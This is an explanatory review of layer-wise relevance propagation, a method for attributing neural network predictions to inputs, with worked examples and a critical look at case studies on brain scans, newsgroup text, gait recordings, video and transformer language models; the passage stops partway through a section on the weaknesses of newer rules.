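# Layer-wise relevance propagation on brain scans, text, gait and video: what the case studies found and how far they can be trusted

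## What is layer-wise relevance propagation, and how is it applied to scans, words, movement and video?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains individual predictions of a neural network. It starts with the network's score for one input, such as a photograph or a brain scan, and works backwards through the layers, dividing the score at each step until every pixel or measurement has a share. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) and tried it on photographs, handwritten digits and synthetic pictures of circles and polygons. Researchers have since applied it to MRI scans, text, recordings of human walking (gait) and video.

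### The score and what it means to explain it

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by learned weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. This is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A classifier's last layer has one neuron per class, which outputs that class's score, and training adjusts the weights until the correct class tends to score highest. LRP is applied after training and doesn't change the weights.

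Most classifiers convert their final scores into probabilities with a softmax function, but LRP starts from the scores themselves. In *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognise 57 people by their walk. To explain a prediction, they removed the softmax, kept the score of the class of interest, and set the other outputs to zero. LRP then divides the remaining score, written f(x) for an input x.

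LRP explains a network's prediction for one particular input, which is a different task from describing what the network has learned in general. Activation maximisation, by contrast, describes a whole class. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) presents it as a search for the artificial input that maximises the class's score. The resulting prototype may have little to do with the input being explained. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of bicycles. Wheels and a handlebar may be what distinguishes bicycles on average, but if something hides both of them in a particular photograph, a correct prediction must rest on other evidence, perhaps the cyclist.

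Relevance is the share of the output score that LRP assigns to an input or an intermediate neuron. Positive relevance counts towards the class and negative relevance counts against it. A relevance map, which many papers call a "heatmap", shows the relevance of every input, arranged in the layout of the data.

### The basic rule and conservation

Take a neuron j somewhere in the network. During the prediction it received from each neuron i in the layer below a contribution z_ij = x_i · w_ij, where x_i is the output value of neuron i and w_ij the weight of the connection. These contributions and the bias add up to z_j. Suppose the backward pass has already reached neuron j and given it the relevance R_j. The basic rule divides R_j among the neurons below in proportion to what each of them contributed:

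R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

A neuron that supplied 30 per cent of the sum gets 30 per cent of the relevance. If a neuron's contribution z_ij has the opposite sign to the sum z_j, its share of a positive R_j is negative. Neuron i usually feeds several neurons in the layer above, so its relevance is the total of its shares from them, R_i = Σ_j R_i←j. Relevance passes through the ReLU step unchanged, because that step has only one input and one output. The procedure begins with R = f(x) at the output and stops at the inputs.

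Without a bias, the contributions to neuron j sum to z_j, so the fractions sum to 1 and the shares of relevance that j passes down sum to R_j. Because this holds for every neuron, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevances of all the inputs sum to f(x). This property is called conservation. Montavon and colleagues compare it to current in an electrical circuit, where Kirchhoff's law at every node guarantees that the current entering at one end comes out at the others.

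Two things disturb the balance in practice. The first is the bias, which receives the fraction b_j / z_j of neuron j's relevance. This amount can be assigned to an extra neuron that is always on or spread over the real inputs. The second is cancellation. If neuron j receives contributions of 100 and −99, the sum is 1, and the basic rule passes down 100 times R_j and −99 times R_j. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small stabiliser ε, with the sign of z_j, to the denominator. This keeps the shares bounded but absorbs some relevance (all of it, if ε is very large). Later papers call this the epsilon rule.

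For a linear model, f(x) = Σ_i w_i x_i + b, there is only one layer to cross. The contribution of input i is w_i x_i, the sum is f(x) itself, and the starting relevance is also f(x), so the two cancel:

R_i = (w_i x_i / f(x)) · f(x) = w_i x_i

For a linear model, LRP reduces to weight times input, which statisticians have long used to break down such a model's output. Horst and colleagues present LRP as extending this practice to deep networks. It therefore also inherits any flaws that weight times input has as a guide to the data.

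### Why one rule was not enough

Conservation alone constrains an explanation very little. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that one could spread f(x) evenly over all pixels of every image, or assign all of it to the first pixel, and conserve the total either way. When Bach and colleagues introduced LRP, they defined it by a set of constraints that many formulas satisfy, and warned that a decomposition that conserves relevance need be neither unique nor meaningful. The content of an explanation therefore comes from the propagation rule, the formula by which a neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it.

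The main alternative to the basic rule treats supporting and opposing contributions separately. Write z_ij⁺ for a contribution if it is positive (and zero otherwise), and z_ij⁻ for it if it is negative. The alpha-beta rule is then

R_i←j = (α · z_ij⁺ / Σ_i z_ij⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ_i z_ij⁻) · R_j, with α − β = 1.

The condition on α and β ensures that relevance is conserved, provided that the neuron has both positive and negative contributions. Treating the two signs separately also prevents them from cancelling to leave a near-zero denominator. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) report in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* that α = 2, β = 1 produces sharp maps on a wide range of networks and shows evidence against the class as negative relevance.

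Notation varies between papers. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign between the two terms and require α + β = 1, so their β is negative where Samek and colleagues' is positive. In *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, which applies LRP to MRI scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) write α as 1 + β and report only β. Their β = 0 is equivalent to α = 1, β = 0 in the other papers.

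That last setting drops the opposing contributions altogether:

R_i←j = (z_ij⁺ / Σ_i z_ij⁺) · R_j

This is the positive-only rule, also called the z⁺ rule. If it is used in every layer and the starting score is positive, the map contains no negative relevance, so it cannot show evidence against a class.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, and two hidden neurons without biases. The first neuron computes h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) = 1, the second computes h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2) = 3, and the output is their sum, 4. Because h1 contributed 1 to the output and h2 contributed 3, the backward pass assigns them relevances of 1 and 3, whichever rule is used.

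The basic rule divides h1's relevance of 1 in proportion to the contributions from x1 (2) and x2 (−1), which sum to 1. So x1 gets 2 and x2 gets −1. The contributions to h2 are 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, which sum to 3. The relevance of h2 is also 3, so x1 gets 2 and x2 gets 1. In total, x1 has 2 + 2 = 4 and x2 has −1 + 1 = 0.

Under the positive-only rule, x1 receives all of h1's relevance of 1 because it is the only positive contributor. Both contributions to h2 are positive, so its relevance is divided as before, with 2 going to x1 and 1 to x2. The totals are 3 for x1 and 1 for x2.

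Both results add up to 4, but they differ on whether x2 contributed to the prediction. As long as x1 is larger than x2, the output equals 2 · x1 and x2 cancels out of the formula, so setting x2 to zero leaves the output at 4. In that respect the basic rule is right. The positive-only rule counts what x2 added at h2 but ignores the equal amount it subtracted at h1. There is still some case for its value of 1, because x2 alone would produce an output of 1 if x1 were zero. Conservation can't settle which reading is better, since both results satisfy it. In a network with millions of weights, nobody can check the algebra this way, so experiments are needed to find out whether a given rule misleads.

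### Deep Taylor decomposition

The positive-only rule was originally one of many settings. Montavon and colleagues later derived it from a mathematical procedure they call deep Taylor decomposition, in the 2015 paper mentioned above. Several of the studies on video and other data report their results under that name.

The idea starts from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a straight-line formula. Here the chosen point is a "root point" x̃, an input for which the function is zero and which is meant to resemble x but lack whatever the network detected. The output f(x) is then approximately the sum over all inputs of (slope of f at x̃ in direction i) · (x_i − x̃_i), and each term can serve as the relevance of one input. For a whole deep network, a good root point is hard to find and the neglected higher-order terms can be large. Deep Taylor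 decomposition therefore applies the expansion to one neuron at a time, where both problems are manageable, and chains the results together.

The small network shows how the rule emerges. At the point (2, 1), the relevance of h1 is x1 − x2. We can find a root by holding the opposing input x2 fixed and reducing the supporting input x1 until the neuron outputs zero, which happens at (1, 1). Multiplying the slopes, 1 and −1, by the differences between the point and the root, 1 and 0, gives 1 to x1 and 0 to x2. For h2, both inputs are supporting, so shrinking them together leads to the root (0, 0), and the terms are 2 and 1. The totals across both neurons are (3, 1), which matches the positive-only result.

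The rule therefore depends on which root point is chosen. If inputs can be any real number, choosing the nearest root splits relevance in proportion to the squared weights. All the weights in the small network are 1 or −1, so each hidden neuron splits its relevance equally and the answer becomes (2, 2), which is positive and also adds up to 4. Montavon and colleagues reserve the positive-only rule for layers whose inputs cannot be negative, such as those after a ReLU, and derive a separate rule for pixels, which lie between a known minimum and maximum. The derivation gives reasons for a rule that earlier work had set by trial, but it does not prove that the resulting map is correct, since the root point is still a choice.

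In practice, researchers mix rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes a typical combination, with the epsilon rule in the final classification layer and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below it, which apply small filters across the image. Böhle and colleagues chose β = 0 because early Alzheimer's disease can be very local, and they reasoned that with a larger β, inhibition from surrounding healthy tissue would reduce the relevance of a small damaged structure. Samek and colleagues concluded in 2016 that no single rule works equally well for all models and datasets. Two relevance maps of the same scan, made from the same network, may therefore differ only because of a setting.

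### Sensitivity analysis and guided backpropagation

Sensitivity analysis, an older method, scores each input by how strongly the output would react to a small change in it. The score for input i is usually the squared gradient, (∂f/∂x_i)². These scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, which has no fixed relation to f(x). Montavon and colleagues explain that, for a car detector, sensitivity analysis shows what would make the image more or less of a car, while a decomposition such as LRP shows what makes it a car at all.

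LRP and sensitivity analysis differ most clearly in a linear model, where LRP gives w_i x_i and sensitivity analysis gives w_i². The sensitivity is the same for every case because it does not depend on the input. Samek and colleagues analysed a photograph of a scooter in 2016 and found high sensitivity in stretches of empty street. Painting motorbike-like shapes there would have raised the scooter score, but the empty street was not evidence for a scooter.

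In the small network the gradient is (2, 0), because the output equals 2 · x1 near the given point. The methods compare as follows.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| LRP, positive-only rule | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| LRP, squared-weight rule | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sensitivity analysis (squared gradient) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Sensitivity analysis matches the basic rule here only because of the particular numbers used. Doubling both inputs makes the output 8, so the basic rule gives (8, 0), while the squared gradient stays at (4, 0). In general, for ReLU networks without biases, the basic rule equals gradient times input.

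Böhle and colleagues compared LRP with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues developed in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) to visualise the features inside an image network. An ordinary gradient is computed by passing a signal backwards through the layers and blocking it at every neuron that was inactive during the prediction. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal at every neuron where it is negative, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains. This makes no difference in the small network, because both hidden neurons receive a positive signal. If the output were h2 − h1, however, the gradient would be (0, 2), and guided backpropagation would block the path through h1 and return (1, 1).

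Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) shows that this gives slightly sharper maps than the plain gradient on the same network, but the scores still do not add up to the prediction. Böhle and colleagues interpret a guided-backpropagation map of a brain as showing which voxel changes would alter the outcome most, and an LRP map as showing the evidence for Alzheimer's disease in this patient. A clinician would want the second interpretation, but it is correct only if the chosen LRP rule tracks what the network computes.

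### The perturbation test

The perturbation test checks whether an explanation has ranked the inputs correctly. It removes or alters inputs in order of relevance, starting with the highest, and measures how fast the prediction score falls. If the ranking is correct, the score should fall quickly. Bach and colleagues did this by flipping single pixels of handwritten digits. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, argue that the test suits LRP because the highest positive relevance values are supposed to belong to the parts of the input that matter most for a positive decision.

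Samek and colleagues turned the idea into a general measure. They divide an image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels, replace the most relevant patch with random values, then the next, and so on for L steps. Let x⁽ᵏ⁾ be the image after k replacements. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop in the score:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 0 to L, averaged over all images.

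A larger value means a steeper fall and, on this criterion, a better ranking. With 100 patches replaced, or 15.7 per cent of each image, and 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections, LRP scored higher than both sensitivity analysis and deconvolution, the forerunner of guided backpropagation. On one collection of scenes, sensitivity analysis did worse than a random order. Largely the same people invented LRP and ran this test, though they used other groups' trained classifiers unchanged and did not tune LRP's parameters for the test.

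The test compares how rules rank the inputs and reveals little about the amounts they assign, as the small network shows. Replacing x1 with zero lowers the output from 4 to 1, and replacing x2 as well lowers it to 0, so the average drop is (0 + 3 + 4) / 3, or about 2.3. In the opposite order, the output stays at 4 before falling to 0, and the average drop is about 1.3. The order that begins with x1 correctly scores higher. But the basic rule and the positive-only rule both put x1 first, so they get the same score, although one gives x2 a quarter of the total and the other gives it nothing.

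### From pixels to voxels, words, joints and frames

The rules apply to any numbers that enter the first layer, whether or not they come from an image. Because relevance is conserved, a researcher can add it up over any group of inputs to get that group's share of the score. Samek and colleagues (in the 2016 paper) did this with photographs, summing the relevance inside and outside the box around the labelled object. Most of it lay inside the box for aeroplanes and sheep, while the surroundings received a much larger share for chairs and sofas.

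In a structural MRI scan, the inputs are voxels, the cells of a three-dimensional grid of brightness values. Böhle and colleagues first warp every scan to a standard brain with a resolution of one millimetre, so that each coordinate marks roughly the same place in everyone. They then add up the relevance within each region of an anatomical atlas. Because larger regions collect more relevance simply due to their size, they also divide each sum by the number of voxels in the region. In a further measure, they compare the sum with that for the same region in the average healthy person. They need this comparison because they always explain the score for Alzheimer's disease, which is rarely zero even in people the network classifies as healthy.

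For text, LRP needs an extra step to produce one relevance value per word. A text network of the kind that *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) explains receives each word as a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the word, and LRP assigns relevance to every number in the list. Nobody can read those values, and Montavon and colleagues cite word vectors as an example of a domain that people cannot interpret. Adding up the relevance over all dimensions of a word's vector gives a single value, which can be shown by colouring the word. The sum can hide relevance that cancels out, so a word with +3 in one dimension and −3 in another ends up at zero, just like a word that the network ignored.

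Gait data are curves. Horst and colleagues had each person walk barefoot over two force plates while ten infrared cameras tracked markers on the body, and they resampled every joint angle and force over one stride to 101 time points. One input is, for instance, the flexion of the right ankle at the fortieth time point. They can show the relevance without summing it, by colouring the curve itself red where relevance is positive, blue where it is negative and black where it is near zero. They also rescale all variables to a range from −1 to 1. Because an input's contribution is its value times a weight, a measurement that is zero after rescaling gets no relevance under the basic rule, even if the network would react strongly to a change in it.

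For video, Anders, Montavon and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions*, assign relevance R_p,t to pixel p in frame t of a 16-frame clip. They use the positive-only rule in the hidden layers and the rule for bounded pixel values at the input. They add up the relevance of all pixels in a frame, then divide by the total for the clip to get the frame's share of the prediction. If time made no difference, every frame would have a share of one sixteenth, or 6.25 per cent, so they use this as a baseline to check whether a network relies more on some frames than others.

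### Judging a map by eye

Most people looking at a photograph have an opinion about what its relevance map should show. Samek and colleagues use the example of a handwritten 3 in their 2015 paper. A good map marks the horizontal bar in the middle and the gap on the left where an 8 would have a stroke, and anyone who can read digits can see why. They warn, however, that a relevance map shows what the classifier relies on, and that it need not match human intuition or even highlight the object. Plausibility is therefore an imperfect check on a map, even for ordinary images, which are the easiest case.

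Human knowledge is a much weaker check on relevance maps for gait and brain scans. For subject 6 in the gait study, the relevance was concentrated on the extension of the ankles late in the stance phase, when the foot is about to leave the ground. That may well be what sets this person apart, but no expert had a list of subject 6's peculiarities to compare with the result. A neurologist looking at a scan is somewhat better off, knowing that Alzheimer's disease damages the medial temporal lobe first and foremost. But that knowledge describes patients as a group, and the map is supposed to explain one of them. Relevance in an unexpected region could reflect an unusual patient, a network that has learned something odd, or a propagation rule that put the relevance in the wrong place, and the map looks the same in all three cases.

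Words and video frames are easier for people to interpret than brain scans, but this is only limited help in judging relevance scores. A reader who knows what a word means may not know how often it occurred in each class of the training texts, which is what the classifier had to learn from. Similarly, a viewer can recognise a trampoline in a clip without having any expectation about whether the third frame should count for more than the ninth.

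## What do text classifiers rely on?

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) were the first to apply LRP to language, in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*. They trained a convolutional network to sort posts from internet discussion groups by topic and traced its decisions back to individual words. In *What is relevant in a text document?*, published a year later, the same five researchers compared the network with a much simpler classifier that was almost exactly as accurate.

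Both papers use 20 Newsgroups, a public collection with 11,314 posts for training and 7,532 from a different period for testing. The posts are spread evenly over twenty topics, including space, medicine and motorcycles. The researchers removed headers, punctuation and numbers, and kept at most the first 400 words of each post.

### From a topic score to a word

The network first replaces each word with its word2vec vector, a list of 300 numbers that an earlier algorithm learned by predicting words from their neighbours. Each of 800 filters then scores every pair of adjacent words. Max-pooling keeps only each filter's highest score in the document, and a final layer combines these 800 scores into twenty topic scores.

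LRP works backward through these steps. At the final layer, the epsilon rule divides the chosen topic's score among the 800 maxima. At the max-pooling step, all the relevance of a maximum goes to the place in the text where it occurred, and the other places get none from that filter. The epsilon rule then divides the relevance of the word pair at that place among the 600 numbers in its two vectors. A word's relevance is the sum of its 300 values.

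Max-pooling keeps only each filter's highest score, so the resulting maps are sparse and easy to read. But in a text that repeats its theme, a word's relevance can be much larger than the drop in score that removing it would cause. For example, if a filter scores 5.0 at "space shuttle" and 4.9 at "lunar orbit", all of its relevance goes to "space shuttle", but deleting those two words only lowers the maximum to 4.9.

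### Equal accuracy, different words

The simpler classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM) on a "bag of words". It ignores word order and represents a document with one number for each of the 70,631 words in its vocabulary. That number, the TFIDF value, is the word's count multiplied by a factor that is larger for words found in few documents. The topic score is a weighted sum of these values plus a bias, so LRP assigns each word its weight times its value, plus an equal share of the bias.

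The SVM classified 80.10 per cent of the 7,532 test posts correctly, and the network classified 80.19 per cent correctly, a difference of about seven posts. Versions of the network whose filters covered one word or three words at a time scored 79.79 and 79.75 per cent respectively.

The relevance maps differ far more than the accuracies. One test post from the space group describes motion sickness among astronauts. The SVM's map of the evidence for and against medicine gave large values to "the", "is" and "of", and marked "sickness", "mental" and "distress" as evidence against medicine. The network's map concentrated on words a reader would connect with the topic. The network could also use "weightlessness", which never occurs in the training posts, because its word2vec vector resembles those of related words. The SVM has no weight for such a word, so the word doesn't affect its score.

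Some of this oddness may come from how LRP treats the bias. If the bias for medicine is negative, LRP gives every word present an equal negative share, which can make a word with a small positive weight count as evidence against the topic. The common words appear for a different reason. In the TFIDF formula the researchers used, the factor for frequent words never falls below one, so "the" keeps a large value because it occurs so often.

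For a view of the whole dataset, the researchers listed the twenty words with the highest relevance for each topic in any test post. The SVM's list for medicine includes "she", which one post uses 18 times. Its list for space includes three names:

- "pat" occurs in 16 of the twenty topics, but 54.1 per cent of its occurrences in the training posts are in the space group.
- "henry" occurs 201 times in training, 79.1 per cent of them in the space group.
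- "nicho" occurs in nine training posts, all of them about space.

The names presumably belong to people who posted there regularly. They are a shortcut, meaning that they predict the label in this dataset but have nothing to do with space. Test accuracy does not reveal this because the same people also appear in the test posts. The SVM is linear, so its map follows directly from the sum it computes and is solid evidence about the model.

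The evidence that the network avoids such shortcuts is weaker. Its top-twenty lists look sensible, but many lower-ranked names could together still affect its predictions. Part of the difference also comes from the input. Any word missing from word2vec's vocabulary is represented as a vector of zeros, so the network cannot distinguish one missing name from another, however well the name would predict the topic.

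### Word deletion against sensitivity analysis

Whether the highlighted words look sensible can only be judged by eye, so both papers also report a perturbation test. It deleted up to 50 words from each of the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words, by setting the words' vectors to zero, and tracked the network's accuracy. It compared deleting words in the order given by LRP, in the order given by sensitivity analysis, and in ten random orders.

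The network had classified 4,154 of these posts correctly. When the researchers deleted words from these posts in order of relevance, starting with the most relevant, accuracy fell fastest with LRP, more slowly with sensitivity analysis and slowest with random deletion. For the 809 posts that the network had misclassified, they first deleted the words that LRP marked as the strongest evidence against the true topic. Accuracy rose most with LRP. Since accuracy on these posts starts at zero and can only rise, the rise is meaningful only in comparison with random deletion. The 2017 paper adds a third test on the misclassified posts, deleting the words that most supported the wrong answer, and LRP again corrected the most errors.

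LRP and sensitivity analysis ranked the same word as most relevant in 81.9 per cent of 1,165 posts on space, medicine and computer graphics. They agreed on the top two words in 42.6 per cent of posts and on the top four in only 4.0 per cent. The main difference is that LRP scores also show whether a word counts for or against a topic. The motion-sickness post mentions a roller coaster "ride", and LRP gives that word a strongly negative score for every topic shown except motorcycles. Sensitivity analysis squares the gradient, so its scores show only that the word matters. It gives its lowest scores to words that make no difference, and deleting them from misclassified posts had even less effect than deleting random words.

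That makes sensitivity analysis a weak baseline in the tests on misclassified posts. Gradient times input, which has a sign, would have been a stronger one, but neither newsgroup paper tested it. In ReLU networks, the basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input, and *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) reports that this also holds with max-pooling. In the newsgroup network, LRP therefore differs from gradient times input only through a stabiliser of 0.01 and the bias shares that LRP spreads over the inputs. The papers' results are good evidence that LRP works better than the squared gradient, but they don't show whether propagating relevance layer by layer gained anything in this network.

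### Does deletion create unnatural text?

A post with fifty words removed is unlike anything people write, so the network may misclassify it because the text is damaged rather than because the removed words were evidence for its class.

In these experiments, there is fairly good evidence that deleting relevant words does harm because the words are lost, not just because deletion leaves gaps. A deleted word becomes a vector of zeros, as does any word that word2vec lacks, so the network's training data already contained such gaps. Random deletion leaves just as many gaps but does much less harm. *What is relevant in a text document?* also repeats the random test using only words that word2vec knows, so that no deleted word was already zero, and the result hardly changes.

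The answer is less convincing late in the test. Training posts contain scattered unknown words, but by then the shortest posts in the test have lost up to half their text, including most of the words that show their topic. The early part of each curve is therefore more trustworthy than the end.

The objection also applies to a finding about filter size. Accuracy fell more steeply in the networks with two-word and three-word filters than in the one with single-word filters, which the 2017 paper takes as weak evidence that the larger filters respond to phrases. But the steeper fall could also occur because a one-word gap in the text affects two positions of a two-word filter and three of a three-word filter, but only one of a single-word filter.

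*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds the objection into its definition of a faithful explanation. Under this definition, an explanation is faithful only with respect to a particular kind of intervention, such as blanking out words. The relevance scores must predict how the intervention changes the output, and the model must have been trained on inputs altered in the same way. Deleting a few words from a newsgroup post comes close to meeting the second condition, but many later tests on larger models do not clearly meet it.

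### Document vectors and "explanatory power"

The network and the SVM cannot be compared by deleting words, because removing a word affects each model differently. To compare them, *What is relevant in a text document?* proposes the explanatory power index, which measures how well a document's topic can be recovered from a summary weighted by relevance.

To build the summary, multiply each word's vector x_t by the word's relevance R_t and add up the results:

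d = Σ_t R_t · x_t

A finer version weights each of the 300 dimensions by its own relevance, d_i = Σ_t R_i,t · x_i,t. This can pick out the part of a word's vector that mattered, which should help with words that have several meanings. For the SVM, the summary is simply the list of word relevances, with 70,631 entries. The measure then takes these steps:

1. Compute the summary vector of every test document, using relevance for the topic that the model predicted, and scale it to length one.
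2. Split the documents at random into halves. Classify each document in one half by a vote among its K nearest neighbours in the other half, whose true topics are known.
3. Repeat this for ten random splits, average the accuracy for each K, and report the best average.

The table shows the accuracies in per cent, with the dimension-by-dimension version for the network with two-word filters.

| Weighting | Word vectors (network) | Word counts (SVM) |
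|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 62.1 | 66.7 |
| TFIDF | 68.2 | 75.9 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 79.9 | 78.4 |
| LRP | 80.8 | 79.8 |

The summaries contain the model's prediction, so the results do not safely support the paper's conclusions that LRP explains better than sensitivity analysis and that the network has more explanatory power than the SVM. A rule could ignore the text and put the whole score on one number in the first word's vector, using the first number if the predicted topic is space, the second if it is medicine, and so on. This rule would conserve relevance. After scaling, each summary would have a single non-zero entry that identifies the predicted topic, so its nearest neighbours would be documents with the same prediction. A vote among enough of them would reproduce the network's own answers, so this worthless explanation would get an index of about 80 per cent, about the same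 as LRP.

This also explains why the best values are so close to the models' test accuracies. The TFIDF and uniform summaries use no labels, while the LRP summaries use a classifier trained on 11,314 labelled posts. The large lead of the LRP summaries over TFIDF mostly reflects that training. A better model should also get a higher index whatever the quality of its explanations. The three networks rank in the same order on test accuracy and on the index, although the gaps are too small to be strong evidence.

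Word vectors alone do not explain the result, since without relevance they do worse than word counts. They may still give the network an advantage in the final comparison, because two space posts with no words in common can be close together when represented by word vectors but not by word counts. The network leads the SVM by one percentage point, which the paper reports as significant only at the 10 per cent level.

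The comparison between LRP and sensitivity analysis on the same network is fairer because the predictions and word vectors are identical, but the formula still gives LRP some advantage. In a linear model R_i is w_i · x_i, so the finer summary contains w_i · x_i², which always has the same sign as the predicted topic's weight, regardless of the text. The index measures how much topic information the weighted vectors carry, which is useful for searching or sorting documents, but it doesn't test whether the relevance went to the right words.

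### Passing relevance through the gates of an LSTM

The newsgroup network combines its inputs only by adding and taking maxima. Later text models also multiply one learned quantity by another, and the basic rule doesn't cover products, because if z = a · b, neither factor contributes a separate part of the total.

The problem first arose with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory. (Researchers have trained LSTMs on functional MRI as well as on text.) At each step, a signal computed from the current word is multiplied by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal enters the memory. A "forget gate" scales down the old memory in the same way. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) writes the update of one memory cell as

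new memory = forget gate · old memory + input gate · signal

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed that when a gate multiplies a signal, the signal receives all the relevance and the gate receives none. The new memory is the sum of two such products, which share its relevance in proportion to their size. For example, if the old memory is 2, the forget gate 0.5, the current signal 6 and the input gate 0.5, the new memory is 2 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.5 = 1 + 3 = 4. If the new memory has a relevance of 4, the old memory receives 1 and passes it on to earlier words, and the current signal receives 3.

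The rule treats signals as carrying content and gates as only regulating it, so a word whose main effect is to open or close a gate gets no relevance for doing so. One example would be a "not" that makes the network discard what it has read. The rule still did better than an earlier gradient-based method on a bidirectional LSTM that sorted sentences into five grades of sentiment. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* found that two other methods, occlusion (removing a word and measuring the change) and contextual decomposition, gave inconsistent results even for an LSTM with a single hidden unit.

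### Attention and normalisation in transformers

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, reads all the tokens of a text together (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its attention heads replace the vector of each token j with a weighted average of the other tokens' vectors:

y_j = Σ_i p_ij · x_i

The weight p_ij depends on how well a "query" computed from token j matches a "key" computed from token i, and a softmax makes the weights for each j add up to 1. Attention uses these weights to average vectors called "values", so it again multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text. A second new component, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation.

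Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out what gradient times input does in these two places. In LayerNorm it loses nearly everything. Doubling all the inputs leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is almost zero. Their formula for the total relevance is

Σ R(x_i) = (1 − Var / (ε + Var)) · Σ R(y_i)

where Var is the variance of the inputs and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, only about 0.001 per cent of the relevance gets through. In an attention head the total also changes, because the weights and the values tend to vary together.

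Their remedy resembles the LSTM rule. When computing the explanation, they treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as fixed numbers, which makes both components linear, and then apply the basic rule. Suppose a head averages two one-number values, 4 and 2, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, and a relevance of 3.5 splits into 3 and 0.5. Queries and keys receive no relevance. The method takes little code to implement. The researcher stops the software from computing gradients through the fixed quantities, then calculates gradient times input as usual.

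Ali and colleagues tested the rules by starting with a sentence made only of unknown-word tokens and restoring the real words, most relevant first. A good ranking should bring back the correct prediction quickly. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the area under the resulting curve was 0.847 for gradient times input. Holding only the attention weights fixed raised it to 0.855, holding only LayerNorm fixed raised it to 0.907, and doing both raised it to 0.908. On the longer IMDB reviews, the attention rule alone was slightly worse than no change (0.911 against 0.920), and both rules together reached 0.939. Nearly all the improvement in this test came from the LayerNorm rule, although the attention rule raises the harder conceptual question.

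They also looked for bias in DistilBERT, a small public transformer trained on SST-2 to label reviews as positive or negative. Women's and men's names had similar relevance overall, but some individual names had clear effects. "Lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed the prediction towards positive, while "chan", "saddam hussein" and "castro" pushed it towards negative. The researchers interpreted this as a bias in favour of common Western male names. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation, since "coen" in a film review probably refers to the directors, whose films critics tend to like. As with "henry" in the newsgroups, the map shows that the model uses the name, but finding out why requires checking the training texts.

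*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) dropped the assumption that attention weights are fixed. Its rule splits the relevance of a product equally between the two factors. In the example above, the values would get 1.5 and 0.25, and the attention weights would get the same amounts. The weights' share then passes through the softmax by gradient times input and on to the queries and keys, so a token can get credit for directing attention as well as for supplying content. The softmax step doesn't conserve relevance exactly. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) justifies the gap by comparing it to a bias, because a softmax has a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero. In tests on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5, Achtibat and colleagues found that AttnLRP was more faithful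 than the alternatives and took about as much computation as one backward pass.

### Two weaknesses of the newer rules

Splitting relevance equally between the factors of a product makes the explanation depend on how the programmer wrote the product. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with y = x1 · x2 · x3 for inputs of 2, 3 and 4, which gives 24. Multiplying x1 by x2 first gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying x2 by x3 first gives 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any input to zero removes the whole 24. The paper also compares two versions of a simple attention network for handwritten digits that compute the same function in a different order. Their AttnLRP relevances had a correlation of only 0.79.

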